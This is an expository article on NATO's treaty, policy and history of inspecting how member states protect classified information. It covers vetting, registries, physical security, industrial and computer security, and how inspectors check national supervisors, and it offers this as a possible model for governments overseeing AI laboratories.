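# NATO inspections of how member states protect classified information, and their use as a model for AI oversight

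## Who is responsible for protecting NATO secrets

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. To plan their common defence, its members share a good deal of secret information with one another and with NATO's headquarters in Brussels. Once a country shares a document, it depends on the recipients' safes, staff and computers to keep the contents secret. The allies therefore follow common rules for protecting such documents, and the NATO Office of Security (NOS), part of NATO's International Staff, periodically inspects the member states to see how well their systems work.

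Each member state has its own authority that supervises the ministries, bases and companies holding NATO secrets. The NOS checks that authority as well as offices under it, so much of what its inspectors examine is supervision. Governments rarely let outsiders do this in matters of national security. The arrangement may also be useful for artificial intelligence, because a government that supervises security at its own AI laboratories may want to know whether another government is doing the same job properly. NATO has dealt with a similar question for decades.

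### What counts as a NATO secret

NATO classified information is information that carries a secrecy marking and that either NATO produced or a member state submitted to NATO. This definition comes from a treaty that the allies signed in 1997, the Agreement for the Security of Information. The treaty's authentic English text is in the Dutch government's legal database (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tussen de Partijen bij het Noord-Atlantisch Verdrag*, 1997). The treaty defines information as knowledge that can be communicated in any form. Classified material includes machinery and weapons, finished or unfinished, and documents include maps, sketches, carbon copies, ink ribbons and removable computer storage.

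The markings have four levels, graded by the harm a leak would do to the alliance, and each member state matches them to its own national levels. Poland's internal security agency, the Agencja Bezpieczeństwa Wewnętrznego (ABW), for example, publicly explains the country's part in the scheme in *Ochrona informacji niejawnych międzynarodowych w sferze cywilnej i wojskowej*.

| NATO level | Harm to NATO if it leaks | Polish equivalent | How long a Polish clearance lasts |
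|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage | Ściśle tajne | 5 years |
| NATO SECRET | Grave damage | Tajne | 7 years |
| NATO CONFIDENTIAL | Damage | Poufne | 10 years |
| NATO RESTRICTED | Detriment to its interests or effectiveness | Zastrzeżone | No clearance needed |

ATOMAL is an extra marking for nuclear weapons information shared within the alliance, and a document carries it alongside one of the four ordinary classification levels. It has its own treaty, on co-operation regarding atomic information. The preamble, as reproduced on Latvia's legal database (Likumi.lv, *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*), refers to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as a law written with such sharing in mind. Regardless of the treaty's other terms, the United States may limit distribution of the atomic information it supplies, name the categories of people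 who may see it, and add any other restriction it thinks necessary, according to the text on Overheid.nl (1965).

That is a strong form of originator control, a rule for all NATO secrets under which whoever produced the information decides how others may use and release it. The 1997 Agreement contains a more limited version. A state that receives classified information must keep its original classification, use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty and the decisions that follow from it, and not pass it to anyone outside NATO without the originator's consent. These limits apply however long the state holds the information.

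Access to NATO classified information depends on two conditions. One is a security clearance, a government's finding that a person is loyal and trustworthy enough to see secrets without unacceptable risk. The other is need-to-know, which means that even a cleared person sees only the information their job requires. A Polish official needs both, plus a certificate of training in the handling rules, to read anything classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. For NATO RESTRICTED, written permission from the head of the official's organisation can replace the clearance.

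The allies take each other's security clearances largely on trust. Under the Agreement, each state vets its own nationals, and the others need only cooperate when asked. When Polish officials travel, they carry an English-language certificate from the head of the ABW confirming that they meet the requirements. The host ordinarily has little other evidence that they do. If Polish vetting were careless, French and Canadian secrets would be at risk along with Polish ones, and neither the French nor the Canadian government would have an obvious way of finding out.

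A registry is an office that receives, records, distributes and accounts for the most sensitive documents. Its staff must be able to say where each numbered copy of a COSMIC TOP SECRET document is and who has read it.

### The treaty and the policy beneath it

The allies signed the Agreement in Brussels on 6 March 1997 to replace a security agreement from the 1950s. It entered into force on 16 August 1998, according to the US government's depositary record for the *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*. New NATO members accede to it separately. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024 but did not deposit its instrument of accession to the Agreement until 3 July, and was bound by it from 2 August, according to the Swedish foreign ministry's *Avtal mellan parterna i nordatlantiska fördraget om informationssäkerhet* (2024).

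Article 1 of the Agreement contains the duties already described, which are to protect the information, keep its classification, use it only for treaty purposes and not pass it outside NATO. Article 2 requires each state to establish a national security authority for NATO activities, and the parties to set security standards that "ensure a common degree of protection for classified information". Under Article 3, everyone with access to information classified CONFIDENTIAL or above must obtain a clearance before taking up their duties. Article 4 makes the Secretary General, NATO's senior official, responsible for ensuring that NATO itself applies the Agreement.

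The articles do not provide for inspections. Article 4 makes the Secretary General responsible only for NATO's own application of the rules, and governments remain responsible for applying them in the member states. The NOS's power to inspect national systems comes from the policy that NATO's members adopted to put the Agreement into practice.

That policy is *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (C-M(2002)49-REV1). The original dates from 17 June 2002 and the first revision from 20 November 2020. One enclosure sets out the basic principles and divides up the duties. Others cover people, buildings, documents, computer systems, industrial contracts and relations with non-NATO entities (states and organisations that receive NATO secrets under a security agreement). The standards are minimums, and a state may be stricter at home. The "common degree of protection" is therefore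 a shared minimum, which two allies can meet with quite different systems.

The policy is supplemented by more detailed directives, one for each field, which change more often than the policy does. NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024), which covers communication and information systems, was a fourth revision. It came out in November 2024 and still cited the 2020 text as the governing policy, so the 2020 revision remained in force at least until then.

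How far the Agreement and the security rules issued under it have the force of domestic law varies by country. Finland was unusually explicit: after it joined NATO in 2023, a government decree brought both into force and cited the 2020 revision of the rules by its reference number (Valtioneuvosto, 2023). A Finnish official who ignores the rules therefore violates Finnish law as well as an agreement among allies.

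### Who does what

Most of the responsibility falls to the national security authority, usually abbreviated NSA but unrelated to the American intelligence agency of that name. Under the Agreement, each state decides where in its government to put this authority. In Poland the role belongs by statute to the head of the Agencja Bezpieczeństwa Wewnętrznego (ABW), a domestic security service, and in the United States it belongs to the Secretary of Defense. The ABW lists the tasks as introducing NATO's standards, ensuring that NATO secrets have the right level of protection, supervising the whole system for secrets shared with other states and organisations, and working with NATO's security staff and the equivalent authorities in other member states. The same office does this work for the secrets of the European Union and the European Space Agency.

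Companies may also hold NATO documents, for example when they build part of a NATO radar. The designated security authority supervises these companies and applies the rules to them. Some states have a separate body for this, and others give the job to the national security authority.

On NATO's side, the North Atlantic Council is responsible for the security policy as a whole. It is the alliance's highest political body, and every member has a seat and must agree to its decisions. The Security Committee, made up of representatives of the member states' security authorities, reviews the policy, reports to the Council and issues the directives. The committee approved the 2024 computer directive by silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a text that is approved unless a member objects before the deadline.

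The NOS is part of the Joint Intelligence and Security Division at NATO headquarters. It advises, coordinates, carries out inspections, and manages security within NATO's own bodies, although NATO's two strategic military commands have their own security authorities. It also contributes to the rules, since the official responsible for the 2024 directive worked in the NOS.

The roles overlap, because the authorities whose work the NOS inspects also sit on the committee that approves the standards, and the NOS helps to write them. A company auditor would call this a conflict of interest. Among sovereign states, it may well be necessary for inspections to happen at all, because a government will more readily accept a visit that tests it against rules it agreed to. It also means that the standards can be no stricter than the members will accept.

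### Two layers of checking

The national security authority inspects the organisations in its own country that hold NATO secrets, at least every 24 months if they hold COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL documents. The NOS inspects the national system by checking whether the authority has a full list of the registries, visits them, notices problems and gets them fixed. When NOS inspectors visit an individual registry, their findings are also evidence of how well the authority supervises it.

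This division of work is practical because a national authority has legal powers over its own officials and companies that no office in Brussels has, and its staff speak the language and can visit far more often. But it can't give the other allies an independent view of itself, which is why the NOS inspects it. In Poland, the ABW supervises registries, vets readers and issues the certificates that foreign hosts rely on. A weakness in the ABW would therefore affect all three, and nobody beneath it in the Polish system is well placed to report it.

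National authorities detect most security lapses. If a registry clerk in a provincial barracks stops recording who reads which documents, a national inspector is the person likely to discover it. The NATO Office of Security (NOS) might happen to visit the same registry, but it is more likely to notice that the national authority has not visited that barracks in four years.

### One document on its way to a reader

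In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an official at NATO headquarters writes an assessment classified COSMIC TOP SECRET, and one numbered copy is meant for a department head in a civilian ministry in Warsaw.

In Brussels, the official marks the document and takes it to the headquarters registry, which records it and assigns the copy numbers. NATO is the originator and remains so wherever the copies go. While the document is in the building, NATO is responsible for it. That responsibility ultimately rests with the Secretary General, and the NATO Office of Security (NOS) oversees the arrangements.

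A courier carries the copy to Poland's central registry, the country's point of entry for documents at this level. Responsibility passes from NATO to Poland when the registry signs a receipt. The control officer who runs the registry must then account for the copy. The head of the ABW ranks above that officer as Poland's national security authority.

The central registry sends the copy to the ministry's own registry, which NATO calls a sub-registry, and gets a receipt. To open one, the head of a Polish civilian organisation must apply to the head of the ABW, who decides whether to enter the sub-registry in an official list. Inspectors from the ABW or Poland's military counter-intelligence service check that the premises meet NATO's rules. Once the copy arrives, the sub-registry's staff are responsible for it day to day, and the head of the ministry is responsible for the sub-registry.

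(Some countries add another rung. In the Pentagon, the sub-registry serving the Office of the Secretary of Defense has passed documents on to smaller "control points", which it inspected every 18 months and whose COSMIC and ATOMAL holdings it counted once a year.)

When the department head comes to read the assessment, the sub-registry checks for a valid clearance at the right level, the training certificate and a reason to see this particular document. The reader signs the record, reads the copy and returns it. From then on, the reader is personally responsible for keeping the contents secret, while the ABW is responsible for having judged the reader trustworthy. If the department head thinks a colleague in a non-NATO government should see the assessment, the request has to go back to Brussels, because only the originator can approve it.

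If a paper copy goes missing, investigators can trace the receipts back to the last person who signed for it. Computer networks have no equivalent moment of handover, and a system that NATO extends into a national ministry may have no clear boundary. The 2024 directive therefore requires the parties to agree formally who is responsible for each part of a shared system's security. Within each organisation, the head must ensure that the security measures exist, that competent staff run them and that somebody audits them regularly.

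## How inspection of national systems began

Inspections of national systems began in NATO's earliest years, when twelve governments started sending each other war plans. Some doubted that the others could keep secrets, and British officials put their doubts about France in writing.

### British doubts about France

Before NATO had a security system, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee examined the security problems that the new alliance would create. Its paper, *Atlantic Pact Organisation Security*, went to the British Chiefs of Staff in October 1949. Two months later the Standing Group, a body of American, British and French officers that directed NATO's military work, proposed a common system for protecting secrets. The North Atlantic Council approved it on 6 January 1950, according to NATO's *Security Documents, 1952-1958*, a guide to the alliance's archives. The system included a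 security agreement for the members' chiefs of staff to sign, though Iceland had no chief of staff. Each state promised to keep the classifications that other members gave their information and not to pass that information on without consent.

By June the British had evidence that a signature might not be enough. *Security in a Certain Country* (1950), a top secret report by the Joint Intelligence Committee, cited various sources as evidence of "a serious lack of security in the French Service Ministries", which ran the armed forces. The concern was greatest about the Air Ministry. French Communists had sat in government until May 1947, and one of them, Charles Tillon, had run the Air Ministry in 1944 and 1945. The British may well have been worried partly about officials who arrived in those years.

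The British could hardly respond by excluding France, which was one of the three powers on the Standing Group and whose territory would have been essential to any defence of western Europe. They could withhold particular documents, but the French needed to be able to read a joint defence plan. Common rules, with somebody to check that each country followed them, offered a way to keep sharing. It is harder to show that the French case in particular led to inspections, since the common system was already five months old when the June report appeared. The timing is consistent with that explanation, however, as a NATO committee had examined security on site in several member countries by April 1951.

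### METRIC and COSMIC

Britain and France already shared a security procedure with Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg through the Western Union, in which the five countries had planned their defence since 1948. This procedure was called METRIC, and NATO called its own system COSMIC. METRIC papers were the only papers from a body outside NATO that registry staff could file alongside COSMIC ones.

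That rule comes from NATO's *Proposed Revision of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization Security System* (1951), a draft usually known by its reference number, D.C. 2/7. Under the draft, an originator had to put the word COSMIC on four kinds of paper:

- military assessments, plans and decisions at the strategic or operational level
- assessments, plans and decisions that were both political and military
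- economic planning that could give away military plans
- one country's classified information in a paper that another country had circulated, unless the country that owned the information agreed otherwise

The word COSMIC was a warning that a paper needed special handling. It was used alongside an ordinary classification, so a document could be marked COSMIC Restricted or COSMIC Top Secret.

Every member set up a central registry to keep track of COSMIC papers, with sub-registries where needed, and the papers could travel only between registries. The issuing office numbered each copy and got a receipt that gave the serial number but not the title. National authorities cleared readers by name. On 1 July each year the registries counted every COSMIC document they had issued, and control officers were supposed to make frequent unannounced checks in between. An officer who burned a surplus copy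 signed a certificate and sent it to the central registry.

Documents marked only "NATO" got much less special treatment. Each country handled them under its own regulations, as it did its own secrets. This difference probably strongly affected what inspectors could later examine. In a COSMIC registry, they had a common rulebook and a list of numbered copies to count. For ordinary NATO documents, they would have found different national rules in every capital.

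### The first inspectors

The first body with a mandate to inspect was the Security Coordinating Committee of the Standing Group. Its members came from France, the United States and Britain, and it called in representatives of other countries "for assistance when necessary". The committee supervised security throughout the NATO system and periodically examined how well it worked. No member country could open a new COSMIC registry without the committee's approval. It drew up the 1951 draft partly from "on-the-spot surveys" in NATO's central agencies and in certain member countries, which it did not name.

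So allied inspectors were visiting national systems before the alliance had settled who should send them. Three large powers were checking the rest, including the country whose ministries had alarmed the British. The same draft required each member to establish a national security authority, so today's two layers, national authorities and allied inspection, were already present in outline.

The draft then went to the Council Deputies, who represented the governments between ministers' meetings. In June 1951 they gave it to a working group, AC/6. The group did not reach agreement with the Standing Group's committee until March 1952, and the rules came into force on 8 April as D.C. 2/7(Final). The working group still had to consider who should run the system.

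In July 1952, NATO set up two new bodies. A Security Committee, with a seat for every member, would advise the Council on policy. Under it, a Security Bureau would check that members carried out NATO's decisions and periodically examine security in "national and international civil agencies". The Bureau would report its findings to the committee, which gave all the members, not only the three largest, a say over the inspectors. The Bureau formally existed from October 1952, but its first head, J. Brunet, an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, arrived in April 1953. The committee promptly made him its chairman, so he presided over representatives of the states he inspected.

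In June 1953 the Council rewrote the Bureau's terms of reference and narrowed its scope. The Bureau could examine how international civil agencies handled both NATO and COSMIC documents. Inside the member states it could examine only "the COSMIC system in national civil agencies", in the words of NATO's archive guide.

On the most natural reading, the Bureau could not inspect national military bodies. The Standing Group, which had a French member, kept responsibility for security in NATO's military organisation, and the Council told the Bureau to stay in close touch with it. The new civilian inspectors therefore had no mandate to enter a French air force registry, even though that was where the British had found the trouble.

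### Washington's price for nuclear information

The United States had more classified information to share than any other member, and it used this as leverage to change how its allies decided whom to trust. Its sharpest dispute was with Britain, over positive vetting, in which investigators actively look into a person's background and character before the government gives them access to secrets. President Truman had introduced a loyalty programme along these lines for federal employees in 1947, and American officials wanted the British to do something similar.

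For several years the British refused to adopt positive vetting. Many officials found the American methods harsh and distasteful and doubted that they worked. They preferred negative vetting, a less thorough system that mainly checks whether the authorities already have damaging information about a person, backed by stricter criminal penalties for leaks. Because the two governments could not agree, NATO's early rules did not include positive vetting. The 1951 draft required anyone with access to COSMIC papers to be "positively cleared", but it left the screening to each country, so Britain could accept the wording without adopting the American method.

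Britain gave up its resistance in 1952 for two reasons. The diplomats Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, who had been spying for Moscow, had fled there in 1951, which made it difficult to argue that existing checks were good enough. The Americans had also made it clear that Britain would get no information about the development and deployment of nuclear weapons without positive vetting. The British government later admitted that the policy was "alien to our traditional practices" but argued that the security of the state had to come before individual rights.

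NATO's own standard for clearances changed in the same way. By 1964 its policy required much more than a clean record, and the same wording appears in the 1974 pages of NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*. Anyone with access to CONFIDENTIAL information or above had to be of "unquestioned loyalty", with habits and associates that left no doubt about their trustworthiness. Governments were to use background investigations as fully as practicable for people who would see TOP SECRET papers, people with connections to Communist countries, and anyone else whom a foreign intelligence service might pressure.

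The vetting dispute helps to explain why sovereign governments also accepted inspection. They wanted the information, and its main supplier could set terms. There is no sign that they liked having foreigners examine their arrangements.

### The objections of 1955

The same pressure shaped the allies' rewriting of the whole system in the winter of 1954–55. American military planners took the lead and sometimes overrode civilian officials from other countries who thought the military's standards excessive. Security was a dangerous subject in American politics at the time. Senator Joseph McCarthy held his hearings on alleged Communist subversion in the US Army in 1954, and in January of that year the Eisenhower administration boasted that more than 2,000 federal employees had already lost their jobs under its loyalty rules. The Security Committee also had a reason to hurry, because a proposed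 agreement on sharing atomic information could not go ahead until members approved the new rules.

The resulting text, C-M(55)15(Final), remained the basis of NATO's security policy for 47 years. It contained the security agreement of 1950, detailed procedures for handling NATO documents and, for the first time, basic principles and minimum standards for national security systems as a whole. Several governments objected to the draft.

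Canada worried that the Security Bureau might acquire an improper role in shaping national policy. Its representative brought amendments to the Council on 23 February 1955, too late for that day's discussion, and the Council asked for an ad hoc working group to consider them. NATO's archive guide calls the Canadian changes "editorial", which seems to understate their importance. When the Council adopted the policy on 2 March, it recorded that a paragraph in the procedures did not imply that the Bureau "had an executive or other authority within national systems". This was very likely a response to Canada, given the match in subject and date. The inspectors could examine national systems and report on them but could not give orders to anyone in a national ministry.

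Denmark thought that NATO was overreaching by making rules for information that had nothing to do with NATO, and Italy warned that such broad rules might cause constitutional difficulties. Neither got the scope reduced. The 1964 edition still set minimum standards for every part of government, on the grounds that each ally needed to know that the others gave common secrets the same protection. But Denmark and Italy did benefit from the Canadian point, because the only international body that checked compliance had no power to enforce the standards within national administrations.

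(Norway had a more practical complaint. It wanted to abolish the RESTRICTED level, whose definition and rules it found so vague that they would cause confusion. The other delegations disagreed, and Norway withdrew the proposal while reserving the right to bring it back. Denmark tried again in 1958 and lost as well, and NATO still has the level today.)

Another decision of 2 March allowed holders of papers marked COSMIC Secret, COSMIC Confidential or COSMIC Restricted to replace "COSMIC" with "NATO". COSMIC remained only at the top level, which is why the highest NATO classification is called COSMIC TOP SECRET.

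### Two layers take shape

The Bureau was too small to visit every office in the alliance that held NATO papers, so in October 1956 its new head, D. L. Stewart, proposed that national security authorities should inspect the secondary registries in their own countries and send him the results. The Bureau would visit the main registries about every two years and use the trips to build contacts with national officials. The Security Committee accepted the plan at once. In February 1957 it added that the national authorities should inspect their COSMIC sub-registries every year, and their central registries in years when the Bureau did not visit.

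This is much the same as the present division of work, and it seems to have arisen largely for practical reasons. It also suited governments that had just insisted on keeping the Bureau out of their chain of command, because their own people would do most of the document counting.

The division between civil and military bodies remained awkward. In some countries the central registry belonged to the armed forces, so the committee agreed that the Bureau would inspect the main civilian sub-registry instead. In 1958 the Bureau and the Standing Group's security committee agreed on a general division of inspections. The Security Committee accepted it but noted that the American central registry was an exception, since it was inside the Department of Defense and military personnel ran all of it.

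That same year, after the American representative raised the question of security in joint arms production and scientific work, the committee decided that the Bureau could ask a government to arrange a visit to a factory that handled NATO secrets. The Bureau could not visit on its own initiative. Stewart's staff drew up a list of points to examine during these visits.

By 1958, governments had come to accept that other members had a say in where they kept NATO documents. Ten years earlier, a European power would hardly have consulted a committee of foreign security officials about what it kept in its own embassy. In May 1958, France asked the Security Committee for permission to open a COSMIC registry in its Moscow embassy. The other members thought it undesirable to send NATO documents behind the Iron Curtain at all. France offered to limit the registry to NATO SECRET and below, but there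 was still no agreement.

### From the Bureau to the present mandate

Amendments expanded the 1955 policy. By 1964 it described the international inspectors' task more broadly than the Council had in 1953. They were to inspect national systems periodically to make sure that those systems protected NATO information adequately. By 1974 the Bureau's successor had its present name, the NATO Office of Security (NOS).

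Some of the old split between civil and military remained. NATO's *Security Within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1980) required staff of NATO bodies to get approval to travel to countries that posed a special security risk, a phrase that had replaced "Communist countries". The NOS had to be consulted about staff of civil agencies, and a military security authority about staff of the commands.

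In the late 1990s a working group began a secret review of the whole policy. The existing text was not classified, but in February 2002 the NOS refused to release it, saying that only people who needed it for official NATO purposes could have it. Meanwhile, governments hoping to join the alliance were rushing secrecy laws through their parliaments to meet requirements that their citizens could not read.

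The result was C-M(2002)49, which the Council adopted in June 2002 under the old title. By then, the 1997 treaty had replaced the chiefs of staff's agreement, but the inspectors' mandate still rested on the policy. The NOS now works under the 2020 revision. It inspects how a national authority supervises all its registries, which covers much more than the COSMIC papers in civilian ministries that the Council had allowed Brunet to see.

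## What the inspectors examine

NATO judges a national system against five directives, which cover people, buildings, documents, companies and computers. Member states have to follow them. The cover note to NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) calls it "binding and mandatory in nature". The computer directive of 2024 applies to any state that runs a system handling NATO classified information.

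Unlike the rules that the NOS refused to release in 2002, these texts are public. DKSI, the Bulgarian state commission on information security, posts them on its website. Its list has the eighth revision of the directive on personnel, the third on physical security, and the fifth on both the security of information and industry. The directives differ a good deal in age. NATO disclosed the current computer directive only in 2025, whereas the industrial one dates from May 2015, five years before the current policy. (A corrected version followed within a week. That September the Council also amended the policy's enclosure on industry, as NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015) records.)

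The NOS does not appear to have published a checklist, though it may well have one, since its predecessor drew up a list of points for factory visits in 1958. An outsider can only infer from the directives what the inspectors ask to see. That inference is fairly safe where the rules require somebody to keep a record, because an inspector would ask for it. Outsiders have much less evidence about how many records the inspectors sample or which failures they consider serious.

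The directives use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, so a state that ignores a recommendation has presumably not broken a rule, though an inspector might still advise it to change.

### People

Anyone who reads material classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above needs a clearance. The national authority keeps the clearance file, and the office where the reader works keeps a list of people allowed access. An inspector could take twenty names from a registry's access list and ask the authority for the level and expiry date of each person's clearance. Privacy law may prevent a foreign inspector from seeing the details of the background investigation, but the inspector could check whether the two sets of records agree without them.

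Expired clearances are probably the most common failure, because vetting is slow and people stay in their jobs while they wait. NATO's industrial directive lets contractors' staff keep their access for up to twelve months after the expiry date if the authority has already begun the renewal. If an engineer's clearance expired on 1 March 2025 and the renewal was still unfinished a year later, the engineer could no longer read anything classified CONFIDENTIAL or above. The engineer's signature for such a document in the registry's log, dated April 2026, would prove a violation.

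Security officials call the monitoring of people between one vetting and the next "aftercare". Somebody who was a safe choice in 2021 may since have run up debts or gained a relative who works for a hostile intelligence service. In companies, a security officer has to report anything that might reduce a cleared employee's loyalty, reliability or trustworthiness. National authorities also have to share such information across borders. For example, if the Dutch authority learns something damaging about a Portuguese engineer at a Dutch company, it must immediately tell the Portuguese authority, so the two can decide whether the engineer keeps the clearance.

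An inspector could ask for the aftercare reports and ask what the authority did about each one. A country with 40,000 cleared people and no adverse reports in five years very likely has a reporting problem, since it is hard to believe that none of those people got into trouble.

Contractors' staff don't need a clearance for NATO RESTRICTED information, but they must receive a briefing and acknowledge their responsibilities in writing. Inspectors should ask to see the signed form.

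### Rooms, safes and guards

The physical rules are based on security areas, which are spaces with controlled boundaries. Anyone who enters a Class I area in effect sees classified information, perhaps because there are maps on the walls. In a Class II area, staff lock the material away or use similar controls to keep it out of visitors' reach. Only people with clearances may enter a Class II area alone, and everyone else needs an escort or an equivalent control.

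If an organisation can't escort a contractor's workers, such as electricians or cleaners, its invitation to bid must state clearly that they need clearances from the day the work starts. An inspector might therefore ask for the list of people with unescorted access and look for the cleaning company's workers. An organisation's own staff can easily stop noticing a cleaner who has a pass but no clearance and works alone in the area.

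NATO's storage rules have long required COSMIC TOP SECRET documents to be kept in an approved safe inside a security area, with some further protection. This can be a cleared guard who is always present, checks at irregular times no more than two hours apart, or an alarm, as long as the responding guards can arrive before an intruder could break the safe open.

How quickly guards must respond to an alarm depends on the safe. If a safe would resist an attack for ten minutes, the guards need to arrive within ten minutes. Inspectors can check this in the log of alarm tests, which gives the time of each alarm and of the guards' arrival. They should also check when the tests took place, because guards who reach the room in four minutes on a Tuesday morning may need fourteen on a Sunday night, when one patrol covers two buildings. A log with only weekday tests doesn't show that the guards would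 arrive in time at the weekend.

### Documents

A registry has to account for every copy of a COSMIC TOP SECRET document, so an inspector would ask for the registry's log and for the receipts and destruction certificates that support its entries. At this classification level, both the official who destroyed the document and a witness sign the destruction certificate.

The yearly count in NATO's 1951 draft rules continues today as the muster, in which staff compare the log with what they hold. They account for a copy by seeing it, producing a receipt from another registry, or producing a destruction certificate.

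An inspector can repeat part of the muster by taking entries from the log and looking for the copies in the safe, which would uncover missing documents. The inspector can also take documents from the safe and look for their entries in the log. A registry that passed the first check could fail this one if it held documents that nobody had recorded, such as an extra copy an official made before a meeting.

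A destruction certificate with only one signature is an example of non-compliance. A witness must also sign so that nobody has to rely on one person's word. The official may well have destroyed the document, but without the second signature inspectors cannot tell whether it was destroyed or stolen.

### Companies

A company generally needs a facility security clearance to work with information classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. This is a formal finding by the national or designated security authority that a particular site can protect secrets up to a certain level. NATO requires the authority to assess the following before it grants one:

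- the integrity and probity of the company
- the personal clearances of owners, directors, managers and employees who need them
- foreign ownership, control and influence, and any steps needed to reduce the risk
- the site's security arrangements

The company must also appoint a facility security officer, who deals with the authority and is responsible for protecting NATO classified information on the site. The officer must be an employee with a suitable clearance and, for work at CONFIDENTIAL or above, a citizen of a NATO country. The officer must belong to the management or report directly to one of its members. This last condition is sensible, since an officer several levels below management would find it hard to stop a profitable project.

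These duties produce many records for an inspector to examine. The officer carries out spot-checks or inventories, briefs new staff, debriefs people who leave, and makes preliminary enquiries into violations. The authority should receive an initial report of each incident and then a final one describing the corrective action. It should also hear about changes that could affect the clearance, such as a new owner, new directors or a move to other premises.

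A typical failure would be a change that the authority never learned about. For example, a company that makes radar parts might move its workshop across town and keep its clearance, although no official has seen the new building. The security officer should have reported the move. But the directive also requires the authority to have a way of learning about such changes, so an inspector could reasonably ask how the authority expected to find out.

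Subcontracting makes supervision harder. Before passing on classified work at CONFIDENTIAL or above, a contractor must check with the authority that the subcontractor's site and staff meet the rules. NATO's project offices must keep up-to-date lists of the main contractors on each classified project and require each contractor to list its subcontractors. Any national authority or NATO civil or military body can ask a project office for its list.

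The NOS is part of NATO's own staff, so it could obtain the project lists in Brussels and compare them with the authority's list of cleared companies. Finding a company on a project list that was unknown to the authority would be strong evidence of a gap in supervision. There is no public evidence that the NOS routinely makes this comparison, but it is one of the few checks that would not depend on the country's own records.

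An authority can also lose track of a contractor through no fault of its own. If the Norwegian defence ministry awards a NATO contract classified CONFIDENTIAL or above to an Italian company, it gives the Norwegian authority a copy of the contract's security provisions. The Norwegian authority then has to send copies to its Italian counterpart, which supervises the company. If it doesn't, the Italian authority may not know that the company needs supervision.

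A company without a clearance can bid for a contract if bidders don't need to hold or produce secrets at their own premises, but it can't be awarded the contract until the authority has granted the clearance. Losing bidders that received classified papers must return them within 15 working days. It might be useful for an inspector to ask a procurement office for the receipts from its last large tender, because people tend to lose interest in the losing bidders once they have chosen a winner.

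Supervision is much less uniform for NATO RESTRICTED. The alliance doesn't require a facility clearance at this level, although some members do under their own laws. Where national law makes the authority responsible for enforcing the rules for RESTRICTED work, the authority "should" visit the companies. Elsewhere, the office that awarded the contract is responsible for ensuring that the contractor complies. Two companies in different countries could therefore hold the same documents and security officials could visit only one of them, without either country breaking the rules.

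### Computers

The main requirement for a computer system is security accreditation, a formal approval to handle information up to a certain classification level under stated conditions. A security accreditation authority grants it after reviewing the system's documents and evidence of how the system is protected. The official responsible for the system's use, whom NATO calls the operational authority, normally cannot authorise people to start working on it until it is accredited.

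An inspector should first ask for the accreditation statement. It must give the conditions under which the system needs approval again, and the inspector could compare these with what has happened since. An interim statement also has to list the work that remains before full accreditation. If a ministry received interim approval in 2021 with six tasks left to do, and five of them are still not done in 2026, the system has in practice run for five years without full accreditation.

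Other records cover the system's users and components. The organisation's computer security officer must ensure that someone keeps a record of all authorised users and the extent of each one's access, and that staff regularly examine the security logs, which contain authorised users' actions and any unauthorised activity. Users formally acknowledge the operating procedures. The organisation keeps current inventories of the system's software, firmware and hardware components, so that when a flaw is found in a widely used component, staff can tell whether they have it.

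NATO also requires the people who run a system to be separate from those who check it. System administrators, for example, must be adequately separate from the security staff. An administrator who could both copy files and review the only log of the copying could hide a theft. In a small organisation, the head can give all the security roles to one person, with the relevant security authority involved. But that person still can't also be the official responsible for the system's use, who has an interest in getting it running. The accreditation authority must be separate from all the other roles as well.

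A flaw in a computer system is not necessarily a violation. The 2024 directive accepts that any complex system is likely to have vulnerabilities and that some risk will remain after every reasonable precaution. It therefore matters a great deal whether the organisation knew about a flaw, reported it and had a plan for it. An operational authority that knowingly runs a system at a higher risk than the accreditation authority considers acceptable has broken the rules, except in certain exceptional circumstances. (National bodies have more freedom than NATO's own in how they assess the risk.)

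Inspectors can't test every server in a country and presumably don't try, but they can read the results of tests that others have run. The organisation that runs a system checks it regularly or in real time, the security officer arranges assessments such as attempted break-ins, and the accreditation authority carries out or coordinates audits. When an audit finds deficiencies, the accreditation authority reviews and approves the plan for correcting them. An NOS inspector could pick a serious deficiency from an old audit and ask for evidence of whether it was corrected.

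### Inspecting the supervisor

Inspectors could find all the failures described so far in a single building. A site defect is a failure at a place that holds NATO secrets, such as a missing document or a slow response to an alarm. A supervisory defect is a failure in how the national authority oversees such places.

A site's condition is evidence about the national authority, but it can mislead. A registry may be in perfect order because its control officer is conscientious, even though nobody from the authority has visited for six years. Another may have a broken alarm that the authority found in March, with a repair due in May and a return visit booked for June. An inspector of the national system should worry more about the first registry, because nobody would notice if the next control officer were careless.

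It makes sense to start with the authority's legal powers, because a government can usually give orders to its own ministries but needs a law or a contract to get into a private company. The industrial directive requires each authority to ensure that it can bind contractors to its security requirements and that it has the right to inspect and approve their arrangements. An inspector could read the statute and the standard contract clause, then ask what happened the last time a company resisted. The authority's strongest sanction is probably to withdraw the facility clearance, since the contract has to allow for termination if that happens. When it withdraws a clearance, the authority must immediately inform every other national authority and NATO project office that it had previously told about the clearance.

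No directive sets a minimum number of inspectors for a national authority, but arithmetic can show when there are too few. For example, a country with 120 sites that hold COSMIC TOP SECRET or ATOMAL documents must make 60 visits a year to inspect each site every 24 months. If the authority has four inspectors who work in pairs, each pair must make 30 of those visits. If each visit takes two weeks, including preparation, travel and the report, each pair has 60 weeks of work a year. Even with good inspectors, the authority will fall behind unless it hires more of them or makes the visits shorter and presumably less thorough.

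The authority's inspection programme should show which sites these visits covered. An inspector would want a list of every holder of NATO secrets, with the date of the last visit and what the authority found. Even a complete record of visits has limited value if the list omits some sites. NATO headquarters knows which central registry it sent each document to, and the central registry's receipts show where the copies went next, so an inspector can check the list against those receipts.

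Inspectors can use breach reports to check whether staff pass on bad news. At a company, the facility security officer reports a suspected loss to the authority. For a computer incident, the organisation's security officer investigates and sends the conclusions to the accreditation authority. An inspector could follow one incident through the files, noting the date of each report, to see where reporting stopped or slowed down. If the security staff of a large ministry report no incidents for years, some are probably going unreported.

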